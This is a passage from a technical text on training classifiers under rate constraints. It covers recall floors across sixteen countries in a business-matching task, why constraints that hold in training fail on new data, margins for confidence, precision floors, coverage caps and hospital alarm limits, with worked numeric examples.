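| Measured accuracy | matched or beat thresholds in 2018, but never beat them in 2023 | matched or beat all rivals on tables of data in 2023 | ahead of three rivals in the tests of Zhang and colleagues |

A law or policy that forbids decisions based on group membership can rule out group thresholds. They are also hard to set when groups overlap, as the four in Cotter and colleagues' COMPAS constraint do. Each person can have only one threshold, so a developer has to set one for each combination of groups, such as Black women. Ten yes-or-no attributes would make 1,024 combinations, many with too few labelled people to estimate recall.

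## Recall floors in sixteen countries: small partitions and unseen data

Recall can only be estimated roughly for a group with few positive examples, so a classifier can meet a recall constraint on the training data and violate it on new data. In Cotter and colleagues' experiments, this problem was most severe on Business Entity Resolution, a Google task with nineteen constraints, sixteen of which each covered a single country.

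### The business-matching task

The classifier receives two business descriptions and predicts whether they refer to the same real business. Its 37 features include the similarity of the titles and of the phone numbers. Cotter and colleagues trained a neural network with 16 hidden units on 11,560 pairs and kept 3,856 pairs each for validation and testing.

Let Dk1 be the pairs from country k that really do match. For each of the 16 most frequent countries, recall had to be at least 95%, which in standard form is

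p-(Dk1) ≤ 0.05

The same floor applied to chains and to non-chain businesses. The nineteenth constraint required accuracy on non-chains to be no more than 10 percentage points below accuracy on chains, as a rough way of treating small and large businesses alike. This is also a rate constraint, because it limits the sum of the error rate on non-chains and the accuracy on chains to at most 1.1.

A classifier can always meet all eighteen recall floors by labeling every pair a match, which gives a recall of 1 everywhere. A constraint that compares groups can be much harder to satisfy. The drawback of a recall floor is extra false matches, each of which could merge two different businesses into one record.

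In the table, the violation is the largest amount by which the classifier misses any of the nineteen constraints.

| Method | Test error | Violation, training | Violation, validation | Violation, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.1520 | 0.1727 | 0.2172 | 0.2357 |
| Hinge, shrunken mixture | 0.2535 | 0 | 0.0341 | 0.0282 |
| Hinge, best network | 0.2786 | -0.0083 | 0.0437 | 0.0026 |
| Swap regret, shrunken mixture | 0.1983 | 0 | 0.0745 | 0.0898 |
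| Swap regret, best network | 0.1696 | 0.0681 | 0.1224 | 0.1706 |
| External regret, shrunken mixture | 0.2063 | 0 | 0.0741 | 0.0752 |

Cotter and colleagues attribute the unconstrained network's large constraint violation to the difficulty of reaching 95% recall in every region. If the worst-missed constraint is a recall floor, the violation of 0.2357 means a recall of about 71%. On the same assumption, recall is about 86% for the swap-regret mixture, which comes from the proxy-Lagrangian method, and about 92% for the hinge mixture. Both mixtures met every constraint on the training data.

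The improvement came with more mistakes. On the 3,856 test pairs, the swap-regret mixture made about 179 more than the unconstrained network, and the hinge mixture made about 391 more.

The hinge mixture came closer to the floors because the hinge overstates the number of misses. A matching pair with a score of 0.9 is labelled correctly, but the hinge max(0, 1 - score) counts it as a tenth of a miss. To bring the hinge average below 0.05, a network has to push nearly every matching pair to a score of about 1 or more, which also raises the scores of similar pairs that don't match. Three of the four hinge classifiers exceeded their floors on the training data, and this margin offset part of the drop in recall on new data. The developer did not choose the margin and could not control how much accuracy was lost to it.

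### Why a constraint that holds in training fails later

Part of the explanation is sampling error. If a country has 50 matching pairs in the training data, the floor allows the network to miss two of them. If the network's recall on all future pairs from that country is 0.95, its recall on a random 50 has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 50), or about 0.031. The same network could easily have a recall of 92% on one sample and 98% on another.

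Training turns this harmless noise into a bias. Raising recall lowers accuracy, so the training algorithm pushes each network as close to the limit as it can. Networks whose measured recall exceeds their true recall by chance pass the constraint more easily, so the algorithm favours them. The shrinking program, which looks for the most accurate mixture that meets the limits, also favours them. A flexible network can also learn to recognise the 50 pairs it trains on, which doesn't help it with new pairs.

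More constraints make the worst violation larger. Suppose the network's recall is exactly at the 95% floor in all 16 countries, and in each country it has an even chance of falling below the floor on new data. If these outcomes are independent, the probability that the network meets all 16 floors is 1 in 65,536.

More data reduces the problem. On the Filtering task, which has 1.28 million training examples, the violation of the swap-regret mixture rose from 0 in training to 1.3 points on the test set, compared with 9 points on Business Entity. Cotter and colleagues attribute the poor Business Entity result to the number of regional constraints and the very small datasets used for some of them.

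### A failure on Adult

The same study has a clearer case on the Adult income data. The constraint, equal opportunity for the same four groups as on COMPAS, required each group's recall to be at least 95% of the overall recall. The swap-regret mixture had a violation of 0.0176 on the training set and 0.0023 on the validation set. On the test set its violation was 0.0559, no better than the unconstrained classifier's 0.0555, and its error was slightly higher.

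Adult has tens of thousands of records, but few of them bear on this constraint. Only 345 Black people in the training set earned more than $50,000, along with 42 in the validation set and 179 in the test set. If their true recall were 0.90, the standard errors would be:

| Set | Positive examples | Standard error of a recall of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 345 | 0.016 |
| Validation | 42 | 0.046 |
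| Test | 179 | 0.022 |

At an overall recall of 0.90, the 95% ratio allows a group's recall to be up to 4.5 points lower, which is about one standard error on the validation set and two on the test set. The standard errors are larger when recall is closer to one half. At a recall of 0.60, they are about 7.6 points on the validation set and 3.7 points on the test set.

If the Black group was the worst-off group in both sets, the 5.4-point jump between validation and test is about what chance alone would produce. The good validation result was therefore weak evidence. Cotter and colleagues' test figure is also a single noisy measurement, so it doesn't prove that the mixture was useless. All the other constrained classifiers in the experiment had smaller test violations than the unconstrained one, which suggests that the mixture was unlucky.

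### Fitting the parameters and the multipliers on different data

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, proposed a way to reduce this overfitting. Machine learning developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate on data that the model hasn't trained on. Cotter and colleagues treat the Lagrange multipliers as settings of the same kind. Their method works as follows:

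1. Split the training data into two halves, a fitting half and a checking half.
2. Let the model player update the network on the fitting half, with a surrogate in place of the counts.
3. Let the multiplier player count the network's decisions on the checking half, and raise the weight on any constraint that the network breaks there.
4. Repeat the two updates, then run the shrinking program with errors from the fitting half and violations from the checking half.

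The checking half influences the network only through the multipliers. On Business Entity there are nineteen multipliers, however many parameters the network has. The network can still memorise the fitting half, but doing so no longer makes the constraints look satisfied.

The idea for the two-dataset method comes from Woodworth and colleagues' correction on fresh data. Their correction works because adjusting a few numbers after training is enough to satisfy equalized odds, whereas the two-dataset method works with any rate constraint.

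### What the bound depends on

Let m be the number of constraints and n the size of the checking half. Cotter and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the difference between a constraint's violation on new data and on the checking half is less than

B × √[ (m × ln(10B′/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n) ]

Here ε is the precision to which the algorithm solves the game, B is the width of the range of values that one example can contribute to a constraint, and B′ is the largest absolute value of any loss or surrogate. The bound doesn't include the size of the network. In the corresponding bound for training on a single dataset, the gap grows with the complexity of the model, which can be very large for a neural network.

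The proof replaces the continuous range of possible multipliers with a finite grid. For each grid point, an optimisation oracle returns one network, which depends only on the fitting half. The checking half is then used only to choose from this fixed list of networks. A longer list makes it more likely that some network performs well by chance, but the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length, and that logarithm is roughly proportional to m.

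The bound is loose for Business Entity, where half the training data is 5,780 pairs. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and both B and B′ set to 1, it is about 0.03 for one constraint and 0.11 for nineteen. Small partitions make it much looser. To write one country's recall as an average over all pairs, the developer has to divide each pair's contribution by the share of pairs that are matches from that country. If that share is 5%, B is 20 and the bound exceeds 2, although no recall can miss its floor by more than 1. A developer can use the formula to see which quantities matter, but not to choose how much slack to use.

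The accuracy guarantee still depends on the model's complexity. The theory also needs either the oracle or strongly convex losses, so, like the original method's theorem, it doesn't cover neural networks. Cotter and colleagues therefore present the version they tested, which updates both players together, as a heuristic.

### Tests of the two-dataset method

For the first test, Cotter and colleagues built a problem that is easy to overfit. They drew 1,000 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and the classifier had to identify which cloud each point came from, with a recall of at least 97%. Each of its 1,000 features measured how close a point was to one of 1,000 other random reference points, and a width setting controlled how quickly the features faded with distance. At small widths, a linear classifier on these features approaches one that gives each point the label of its nearest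 reference point, which overfits badly.

The experiment split the points equally into training, validation and test sets and averaged the results of ten runs. If half the points come from each cloud, each set has about 167 positives, and 97% recall means missing about five of them. The comparison method used the combined training and validation sets for both players, so both methods saw the same amount of data. The two-dataset method consistently came closer to 97% recall on the test set, with slightly lower accuracy. It helped most for a network with 100 hidden units and least for a linear model, as expected if it works by preventing memorisation.

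The second test used four real datasets. On Communities and Crime, a linear model predicted whether a community's crime rate was in the top 30%. The groups were communities with a high or low share of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White residents, and no group's false positive rate could exceed the overall rate. The Business Entity task had the same recall floors as before and an accuracy condition between chains and non-chains, which the paper states in the opposite direction. Adult had a demographic parity constraint and COMPAS an equal opportunity constraint, each with four groups. For Adult and COMPAS, Cotter and colleagues chose networks larger than needed so that they would overfit.

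Each figure below is a test result averaged over 100 random splits, with the violation after the error. Both constrained columns use the proxy-Lagrangian.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | One dataset | Two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.142, 0.300 | 0.173, 0.022 | 0.199, -0.008 |
| Business Entity | 0.156, 0.278 | 0.222, 0.073 | 0.221, 0.072 |
| Adult | 0.156, 0.075 | 0.156, 0.011 | 0.169, 0.005 |
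| COMPAS | 0.353, 0.046 | 0.353, 0.038 | 0.378, 0.004 |

On three of the datasets, splitting the data brought the test violation close to zero or below it. It also raised the error by 2.6 percentage points on Communities and Crime, 2.5 on COMPAS (about 51 more mistakes among 2,026 people) and 1.3 on Adult, probably in large part because the network had only half as many examples to learn from. A second version of the method, closer to the ordinary Lagrangian, gave a similar pattern.

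The effect of the split is clearest on COMPAS. The unconstrained network exceeded its caps by only 0.4 points on the training data but by 4.6 points on the test data. A multiplier player using the training data would therefore have had almost nothing to correct, and training on one dataset left most of the test violation in place. On the checking half, the multiplier player could detect the disparity that would appear in new data.

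On Business Entity, splitting the data made no difference. The shrunken mixture missed a constraint by 4 points even on the checking half, and the violation grew to 7.2 points on the test set. The likely reason is that the countries are small. Splitting stops the network from memorising the pairs that measure a constraint, but it also halves the number of matching pairs from each country, which increases the sampling error.

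### Choosing the probability that a constraint holds

In *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) worked out how large a margin a developer needs to be confident that a constraint will hold. They start from the result that a classifier trained to meet a single constraint on the sample will violate it in the population about half the time, if the constraint is binding, meaning that the classifier would be more accurate without it. More data makes the typical violation smaller but no less frequent.

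Their remedy is to require

average violation on the sample + z × standard error ≤ 0

where z comes from the normal distribution, and is 1.645 for a 95% chance of satisfaction. Take a country with 300 matching pairs and a floor of 95%. The floor alone allows 15 misses. With nine misses, the miss rate is 0.03 and its standard error is about 0.0098, so the left-hand side is 0.03 - 0.05 + 0.016 = -0.004 and the network passes. With ten misses, it just fails. The network has to find 291 of the 300 pairs instead of 285.

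The standard error changes with the network, which makes the condition hard to optimise directly. Xue and colleagues replace it with a nearly equivalent one that standard algorithms can handle. Under the new condition, the constraint must hold for the worst reweighting of the sample that stays within a set distance of equal weights. For the country with nine misses, the worst reweighting counts each miss about 1.54 times, which raises the miss rate from 3% to 4.6%, still under 5%.

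The chance that all constraints hold drops quickly as their number grows. If each of the 16 country floors has an independent 95% chance of holding, all hold only 44% of the time. To get 95% for the whole set, the developer needs about 99.7% for each country, which means a margin of about 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.6. If the constraints are correlated, the required margin is smaller, and the correlations can be estimated from the data. Xue and colleagues also suggest training once without margins to see which constraints are binding, then adding margins only to those.

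They tested the method on Adult with a logistic regression, setting limits of 1 to 5 points on the gap in approval rates between men and women. They treated the full dataset as the whole population and drew 100 training sets from it, so they could check exactly whether each classifier met the constraint. Plain constrained training met it about half the time. The calibrated versions, set to meet it 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% of the time, did so about that often. The 95% version was about 2 points less accurate than plain constrained training.

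Xue and colleagues criticise the two-dataset method because it gives the developer no control over the probability of a violation. In their Adult experiment, the method met the constraint only slightly more often than plain training, and its error rate varied more from run to run. They attribute the extra variation to fitting the model on only part of the data.

Their evidence comes from two large groups, which suits a theory that becomes exact only as the sample grows. The theory also assumes smooth constraint functions, but rates change in jumps, so for rates they combine a surrogate with true counts, as the two-player method does. The normal approximation behind the margin breaks down for a country with a small sample. If a network finds all 50 matches in a sample, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula adds no margin. But a network with a true recall of 94.2% would find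 all 50 about one time in twenty.

### Ratio constraints and rare groups

Small groups are an even bigger problem when a constraint uses the ratio of two small rates. Suppose the overall miss rate and a group's true miss rate are both 2%, and the group has 50 matching pairs, so the developer should expect one miss. If the sample contains no misses, the ratio of the group's miss rate to the overall rate is 0, and if it contains two, the ratio is 2. In both cases the rates differ by only 2 percentage points. A ratio of recalls, like the one in the Adult constraint, is much steadier because recalls are usually large. Recalls of 0.95 and 0.98 have a ratio of 0.97, while the corresponding miss rates have a ratio of 2.5.

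Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that this difficulty is fundamental. Than studies the ratio of two groups' error rates, with a floor c under the denominator so that the ratio doesn't explode when one group's error is close to zero. Let p be the small group's share of the population. For any learning method, there is a noise-free problem on which the expected error is at least

c × (1 - p) / 4

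Than lets c shrink as the number of examples n grows. A slowly shrinking c controls the ratio tightly. With c = 1/ln n and p = 0.05, the bound falls below 1% only when n reaches about 20 billion. With c = 1/n, 24 examples are enough, but the ratio is almost unrestricted. Than concludes that strict control of ratios can require exponentially many examples, whereas earlier guarantees for gaps need far fewer.

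The bound doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It applies to the best possible learner with or without a fairness constraint, and the error it limits doesn't depend on c. Setting c = 1 therefore implies that no amount of data is enough, because the worst-case problem can assign labels without any pattern, so the examples a learner has seen reveal nothing about the others. Than calls the result a fairness version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which establishes the same for learning in general. The result is a good reason to distrust guarantees that assume nothing about the data, but it doesn't show how many examples a real ratio constraint needs.

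### Unreliable group labels and very many constraints

More data doesn't correct wrong group labels. Suppose a country's partition contains 100 matching pairs, but 20 of them really belong to a neighbouring country. If the network misses five pairs, the partition's recall is 95%. If all five are among the 80 pairs that belong there, recall on those 80 is 93.75%. Pairs from this country that are mislabelled as another country's don't count towards its recall floor.

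Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, studied fair classification when the labels for attributes such as race and gender are noisy. They derived a limit on how badly a classifier can violate a fairness criterion for the true groups when it satisfies the criterion for the noisy ones. They also proposed two training methods that guarantee the criterion for the true groups by accounting for possible errors in the labels. In two case studies, both methods protected the true groups better than training that treated the noisy labels as correct.

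Problems can also have far more than nineteen constraints. Cotter and colleagues expect between 2 and 1,000 rate constraints in practice. For 1,000 constraints, the swap-regret update needs a table with about a million entries, and each constraint may be based on only a few examples. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses one constraint per example. It replaces the list of multipliers with a function that assigns a non-negative weight to every possible example, and training penalises each example's violation in proportion to that weight.

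### How much slack to build in

Cotter and colleagues advise setting constraints tighter than the real requirement but don't say by how much. For a recall floor, a developer can calculate the margin from the number of matching pairs held out from training.

The next table shows how many misses the held-out pairs may contain if the developer wants to be 95% confident that a finished classifier's true recall meets a floor of 95%. In the last column, the 95% confidence covers all sixteen countries at once, assuming that they are independent and have the same number of pairs.

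| Held-out matching pairs | Misses at exactly 95% recall | Misses allowed, one country | Misses allowed in each of sixteen countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | not even zero is enough |
| 300 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 38 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 224 | 208 |

With 300 pairs per country, the network has to find about 97.3% of them to pass for one country and 98.3% to pass for all sixteen. With 5,000 pairs per country, 95.8% is enough to pass for all sixteen. A developer should therefore set a different training target for each country instead of adding the same margin everywhere. Each target should be somewhat above the figure in the table, which applies to the held-out pairs.

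If a country has too few matching pairs, no amount of slack is enough. It needs at least 59 before even a perfect score can establish 95% recall with 95% confidence, or 112 if that confidence must cover all sixteen countries together. The Business Entity test set has 3,856 pairs, which is at most 241 per country on average, and only some of them match. For the smallest countries, the developer would have to label more pairs, combine several countries into one partition, or promise a lower recall.

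These figures assume that future pairs resemble the held-out ones. If businesses in a country start to write their names or phone numbers differently, recall can drop by more than any margin based on sampling error. The held-out pairs also become a less reliable test with repeated use. A developer who trains twenty networks and keeps the one that passes has again selected for luck, and needs new pairs to check that network.

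## Precision floors and caps on the share of positive predictions

A recall floor limits misses as a share of a fixed number of positive examples, such as the matching pairs from one country. Precision has no fixed denominator, because training changes both how many positive predictions the classifier makes and how many of them are correct. A lender who wants borrowers to repay at least 70% of its loans is therefore constraining a ratio of two changing quantities, whereas a rate constraint must limit a weighted sum of rates.

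### How a precision floor becomes linear

Goh and colleagues call precision a ratio metric, because it divides one weighted sum of rates by another. Their method can't use a ratio metric as the training objective. It can handle a limit on one, because multiplying both sides of the limit by the denominator leaves a weighted sum. They work through a floor of 90%. Let D1 be the n1 examples with a positive label and D0 the n0 examples with a negative label. The classifier makes n1·p+(D1) correct positive predictions and n0·p+(D0) false ones, so the floor requires

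n1·p+(D1) ≥ 0.9 × [n1·p+(D1) + n0·p+(D0)]

The bracket is the total number of positive predictions. It is never negative, so multiplying by it does not reverse the inequality. Moving everything to the left gives

0.1·n1·p+(D1) - 0.9·n0·p+(D0) ≥ 0

which means that each false positive cancels out nine true ones. Rate constraints are upper bounds, so the next step changes every sign:

-0.1·n1·p+(D1) + 0.9·n0·p+(D0) ≤ 0

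Replacing p+(D1) with 1 - p-(D1) then removes the negative weight:

0.1·n1·p-(D1) + 0.9·n0·p+(D0) ≤ 0.1·n1

The weights depend only on the floor and on the sizes of the two classes, so the developer knows them before training starts.

For a floor of 0.7, the weights 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.3 and 0.7. In the loan example, the lender approves 60 repayers and 60 non-repayers in group B. The second line gives 0.3·60 - 0.7·60 = -24, which is below zero, so group B fails. The last line gives the same result, since 0.3·40 + 0.7·60 = 54 exceeds the limit of 30 by 24. Group A passes, with 0.3·240 - 0.7·60 = 30. If the lender can't identify any more repayers in group B, it has to approve at most 25 non-repayers instead of 60.

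### Meeting the constraint without the precision

A classifier that makes no positive predictions satisfies every precision floor in this form, because both sides of the first line are zero, even though its precision is undefined. Rejecting all 400 applicants in group B would produce 100 errors, the same number as the current classifier makes. A solver that minimises errors under a floor of 0.7 could therefore stop lending to group B. The lender can prevent this by adding a recall floor or a minimum approval rate, or by maximising recall instead of accuracy.

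The size of a violation is also easy to misread. Training software usually expresses it as a share of the data, and group B's shortfall of 24 is 0.06 of its 400 applicants. But its precision is 0.20 below the floor. To convert a violation ε into lost precision, divide it by the coverage:

shortfall in precision = ε / coverage

For group B, this is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. When positive predictions are rare, a tiny violation lowers precision a lot. Suppose a fraud model flags 1% of 100,000 transactions under a precision floor of 0.9, with a violation of 0.001. Of the 1,000 flagged transactions, at least 900 should be fraudulent, but only 800 are, so precision is 10 points below the floor.

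A small violation also moves the multiplier slowly. In the earlier recall-floor example, a 10-point shortfall raised λ by 0.05. With the same step size, the fraud model's 10-point shortfall raises it by only 0.0005. Multiplying the whole constraint by 100, which is one divided by the expected coverage, brings the increase back to 0.05 without changing which classifiers satisfy the constraint.

Mixtures of models cause a different problem. Goh and colleagues point out that the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values, so a randomised classifier satisfies the floor only for "a precision-like quantity". For example, a program might use two models with equal probability. One makes 100 positive predictions, of which 90 are correct, and the other makes 10, of which 5 are correct. Their precisions are 0.90 and 0.50, an average of 0.70. The linear constraint is based on the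 combined counts, which give 95/110, or 0.864, so the mixture passes a floor of 0.8 even though its average precision is below it.

The average does not help a hospital that draws one of these models and keeps it, just as it did not help the court that drew one network for a whole year. The hospital has an even chance of spending the year with a model at 0.50.

### When a precision floor clashes with parity

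The lender might also want group B's approval rate to be at least 80% of group A's. If group A's rate stays at 0.50, group B needs a rate of at least 0.40, or 160 approvals. Only 100 people in group B would repay, so precision in group B can be at most 100/160 = 0.625. No classifier can meet a precision floor of 0.7 under these conditions.

The lender can satisfy both constraints only by approving fewer people in group A. With a precision floor of 0.7 and 100 repayers, group B can have at most 142 approvals, a rate of 0.355. Group A's rate then can't exceed 0.355/0.8, or about 0.444, which allows 266 approvals. This best case assumes that the lender approves every repayer in group B. If it still approves only 60 of them, the floor allows 85 approvals in group B, and group A's approvals have to fall from 300 to 159. This raises the question of whether a lender should ever close a gap by levelling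 down.

Adding a third requirement can leave no solution, even when each of the three looks reasonable by itself. Suppose the lender also wants a recall of 0.9 in group A. It then needs at least 270 approvals in that group, a rate of 0.45. The 80% ratio then requires at least 144 approvals in group B, where precision can be at most 100/144 = 0.694, which is below the floor. A developer who starts training without doing this arithmetic would see the multipliers grow every round.

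The check works for any group, because the number of correct approvals can't exceed the number of repayers:

precision ≤ base rate / approval rate

The base rate is the share of the group with a positive label, here 0.25 in group B.

### Caps on coverage

A cap on coverage, p+(D) ≤ κ, limits the share of positive predictions the classifier makes but does not constrain their quality. Goh and colleagues give the example of a company that can afford to send a printed catalogue to only 10% of its customers. They add that a developer can use a coverage constraint to compensate for a biased training set.

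Coverage depends only on the classifier's decisions, so the company can measure it on a million past customers without knowing who would have bought something. At 10% coverage, the standard error is 0.03 percentage points. Precision is far harder to measure because somebody has to check whether each positive prediction was right. If a model flags 1% of 10,000 labelled examples, the estimate of its precision comes from 100 cases, and at a precision of 0.8 the standard error is 4 percentage points.

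With coverage fixed, precision and recall rise and fall together, since

precision × coverage = recall × base rate

A developer who uses the full cap therefore doesn't have to choose between precision and recall, because the same classifier maximizes both.

Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, derive the classifier that finds the most members of a rare class when staff can check only a limited share of cases. Suppose a bank can review 100 clients, and it has 80 clients with a 50% chance of defaulting and 200 with a 20% chance. The best plan is to review all 80 and then 20 of the others, which finds 44 defaulters on average. In general, the best rule ranks cases by how much more common their features are in the rare class than in the rest, and flags from the top until the capacity runs out. Fraiman and Fraiman point out that this has the same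 structure as the Neyman-Pearson test, with a cap on flags in place of the cap on false alarms. They also prove that the rule is identical to the error-minimising classifier for a population where the rare class has a different share. A developer can therefore get it by reweighting the classes, and the cap determines the weight.

A classifier that flags more cases than the cap allows needs a different performance measure, because staff can't act on all its flags. Fraiman and Fraiman assume that staff pick at random from the flagged cases. If a model finds 80% of defaulters by flagging 20% of clients, but staff can check only 10% of clients, its effective detection rate is 40%.

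They tested the framework on records of 25,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, resampled so that defaulters made up between 0.5% and 5%. Each run used 4,000 clients to fit the model, 4,000 to set its threshold and 10,000 for testing. With 2% defaulters and enough staff to review 6% of clients, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) had an effective detection rate of about 0.30, compared with about 0.0016 for the same kind of model at its default threshold. For a bank with 10,000 clients, 200 of whom will default, this means finding about 60 of them in 600 reviews instead of fewer than one.

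The improvement is 187-fold mostly because the unconstrained forest used a standard threshold, which suits a rare class badly, and so flagged almost nobody. Choosing 600 clients at random would have found about 12 defaulters, so fivefold is a fairer estimate of the gain. Even with the cap, 540 of the 600 clients reviewed would have gone on to pay. Fraiman and Fraiman also tried SMOTE, a popular method that adds synthetic examples of the rare class. It improved the random forest less than the cap did, and it hardly helped a support vector machine.

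They prove that when a model's scores are already fixed, their method is the same as training normally and then moving the threshold, so any further gain has to come from using the cap during training. In one test, they chose a nearest-neighbour classifier's settings to maximise detection under the cap instead of accuracy, and it found more defaulters than a thresholded version at every level of rarity. In another, they rebuilt a support vector machine from up to 30 of its roughly 100 support vectors (the training examples that define its boundary), adding at each step the one that raised detection most. This version detected the most defaulters in most settings. Both comparisons show that thresholding can leave room for improvement, but they use one dataset and models with little tuning, so they don't show how much a well-tuned model would gain.

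### Hospital alarms with both limits

Hospital alarm systems often need a precision floor because nurses and doctors who receive too many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. They often need a cap as well, since staff can visit only so many patients at a time. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea in which the median answer was that at least 28.5% of alarms should be correct.

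Ratigan and colleagues draw both limits as straight lines on a plot of recall against the false positive rate, known as ROC space. For a floor α and a base rate p, the first line is

recall ≥ [α·(1 - p)] / [(1 - α)·p] × false positive rate

In group B of the loan example, a precision floor of 0.7 and a base rate of 0.25 require recall to be at least 7 times the false positive rate. At the current false positive rate of 0.20, recall would have to be 1.4, so the classifier can't meet the floor by raising recall alone. Suppose the lender can also process at most 100 loans in this group, so that 100·recall + 300·false positive rate ≤ 100. Both limits are met exactly at a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1, which means 70 good loans and 30 bad ones. A classifier that makes fewer bad loans can reach a higher recall.

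For a given recall and false positive rate, the base rate determines whether a classifier meets a precision floor or a cap on the share of positive predictions. If the share of hospital patients who deteriorate falls, a classifier that predicts deterioration can drop below its precision floor even though its recall and false positive rate stay the same. A cap on the share of patients flagged differs from a cap on the number of alarms, because a model that flags 10% of patients produces twice as many alarms when the hospital has twice as many patients.

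Their metric scores a classifier by the share of the permitted region that contains worse classifiers, averaged over a range of weights for misses and false alarms. They applied it to three warning scores that hospitals already use, with data from 362,926 patient stays in Connecticut. In an earlier analysis, a score called NEWS had outperformed the other two. Under the new metric, NEWS was best only when staff could respond to alarms on more than about 5% of cases. When they could respond to fewer, its successor NEWS2 was best under a high precision floor and the Rothman Index under a lower one.

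In a second experiment, the researchers trained more than 140 classifiers on intensive care records to predict death in hospital after the first 48 hours, and compared ways of choosing among them. The loose limits were a precision of at least 0.15 and alarms on at most 50% of stays, and the strict limits were a precision of at least 0.5 and alarms on at most 10%. The table gives the average penalty for mistakes on test data, where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means every prediction was wrong.

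| Basis for choosing the classifier | MIMIC-IV, loose | MIMIC-IV, strict | eICU, loose | eICU, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, ignoring the limits | 0.261 | 0.640 | 0.319 | 0.772 |
| Recall, within the limits | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.336, limits broken | 0.707, limits broken |
| Cost, within the limits (the new metric) | 0.261 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.707, limits broken |

The new metric matched the lowest cost in every column. Every classifier met its limits on the validation data, but some broke them on the eICU test data, including one with a precision of 0.44 where the floor was 0.5. Under the strict eICU limits, only the choice with the highest cost still met the limits on the test data, so part of the apparent reduction in cost came from breaking them. Ratigan and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical variation and, like Cotter and colleagues, recommend setting limits slightly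 tighter than the real requirement.

### Training for precision at a fixed recall

Moving an ordinary classifier's threshold may not be the best way to reach a given recall. Eban, Schain and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives*, illustrate this with a small set of points. The most accurate straight boundary classifies 90% of them correctly, but shifting it until recall reaches 95% reduces precision to 50%. A boundary at a different angle has the same recall and a precision of about 65%.

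To find such boundaries, Eban and colleagues replace the counts with hinge bounds. The hinge loss of an example is never below its true zero-or-one error. Adding up 1 minus the loss over the positive examples therefore gives a number no larger than the true positives, and adding up the loss over the negatives gives a number no smaller than the false positives. For a floor α they maximise the first number while requiring

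(1 - α) × (lower bound on true positives) ≥ α × (upper bound on false positives)

Any classifier that meets this condition and makes at least one positive prediction also meets the actual precision floor. For a linear model, the problem is also convex.

However, the condition rejects many acceptable classifiers. Suppose 60 of group B's repayers score 1 and the other 40 score -1, while 25 non-repayers score 1 and the rest score -1. The lender's precision is 60/85, or 0.71, which meets a floor of 0.7. But each missed repayer has a hinge loss of 2 and so subtracts 1 from the lower bound on true positives, which is 60 - 40 = 20. Each of the 25 bad loans adds 2 to the upper bound on false positives, which is 50. The precision computed from these bounds is 20/70, or 0.29, so the condition rejects the classifier.

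Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ turns the problem into repeated training on weighted examples, where each positive example has (1 + λ)(1 - α)/(λα) times the weight of a negative one. With a precision floor α of 0.7, a repayer has 2.6 times the weight of a non-repayer at λ = 0.2 and 0.86 times the weight at λ = 1. Developers had long tried to reach precision targets by choosing such weights by hand. This method calculates the weight from λ, which it adjusts by gradient steps while training the model.

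Maximising precision at a fixed recall works in nearly the same way. If recall in group B has to be 0.6, the lender approves 60 repayers and its precision is 60 / (60 + bad loans), so it can raise precision only by approving fewer bad loans. Eban and colleagues therefore minimise the hinge loss on the negatives subject to a recall floor, which is close to Neyman-Pearson classification with the two classes exchanged.

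They trained identical networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and measured the gain in percentage points when the network trained for the metric in question:

| Metric | Gain over ordinary classification training | Gain over a pairwise ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 70% recall | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Precision at 95% recall | 24.1 | 0.8 |
| Recall at 70% precision | 12.7 | -0.2 |
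| Recall at 95% precision | 36.6 | 1.9 |

The pairwise loss trains a network to score positive examples above negative ones, without any target for precision or recall. It did almost as well as training for a specific target, so most of the gain over ordinary training came from learning a better ranking. The specific target helped noticeably only at 95% precision.

The method also scales to large datasets because it uses ordinary gradient steps. Eban and colleagues averaged recall over several precision levels to train for the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the whole trade-off. On a Google collection of 300 million images, the area reached 48%, compared with 42% when the usual training continued for the same time. On ImageNet, the area rose from 82.2% to 83.3%, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

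### Equal precision and unequal error rates

Some fairness requirements compare the precision of two groups instead of setting a floor for each. Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups. Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS risk score, defended the score on this basis after ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to receive a high-risk assessment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because four quantities are linked by arithmetic. With p as the group's base rate,

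false positive rate = p/(1 - p) × (1 - precision)/precision × recall

The identity follows from counting. In a group of n people, the classifier correctly labels recall × p × n of them positive. For each correct positive prediction, there are on average (1 - precision)/precision false positives. Dividing the total number of false positives by the (1 - p) × n negatives gives the false positive rate.

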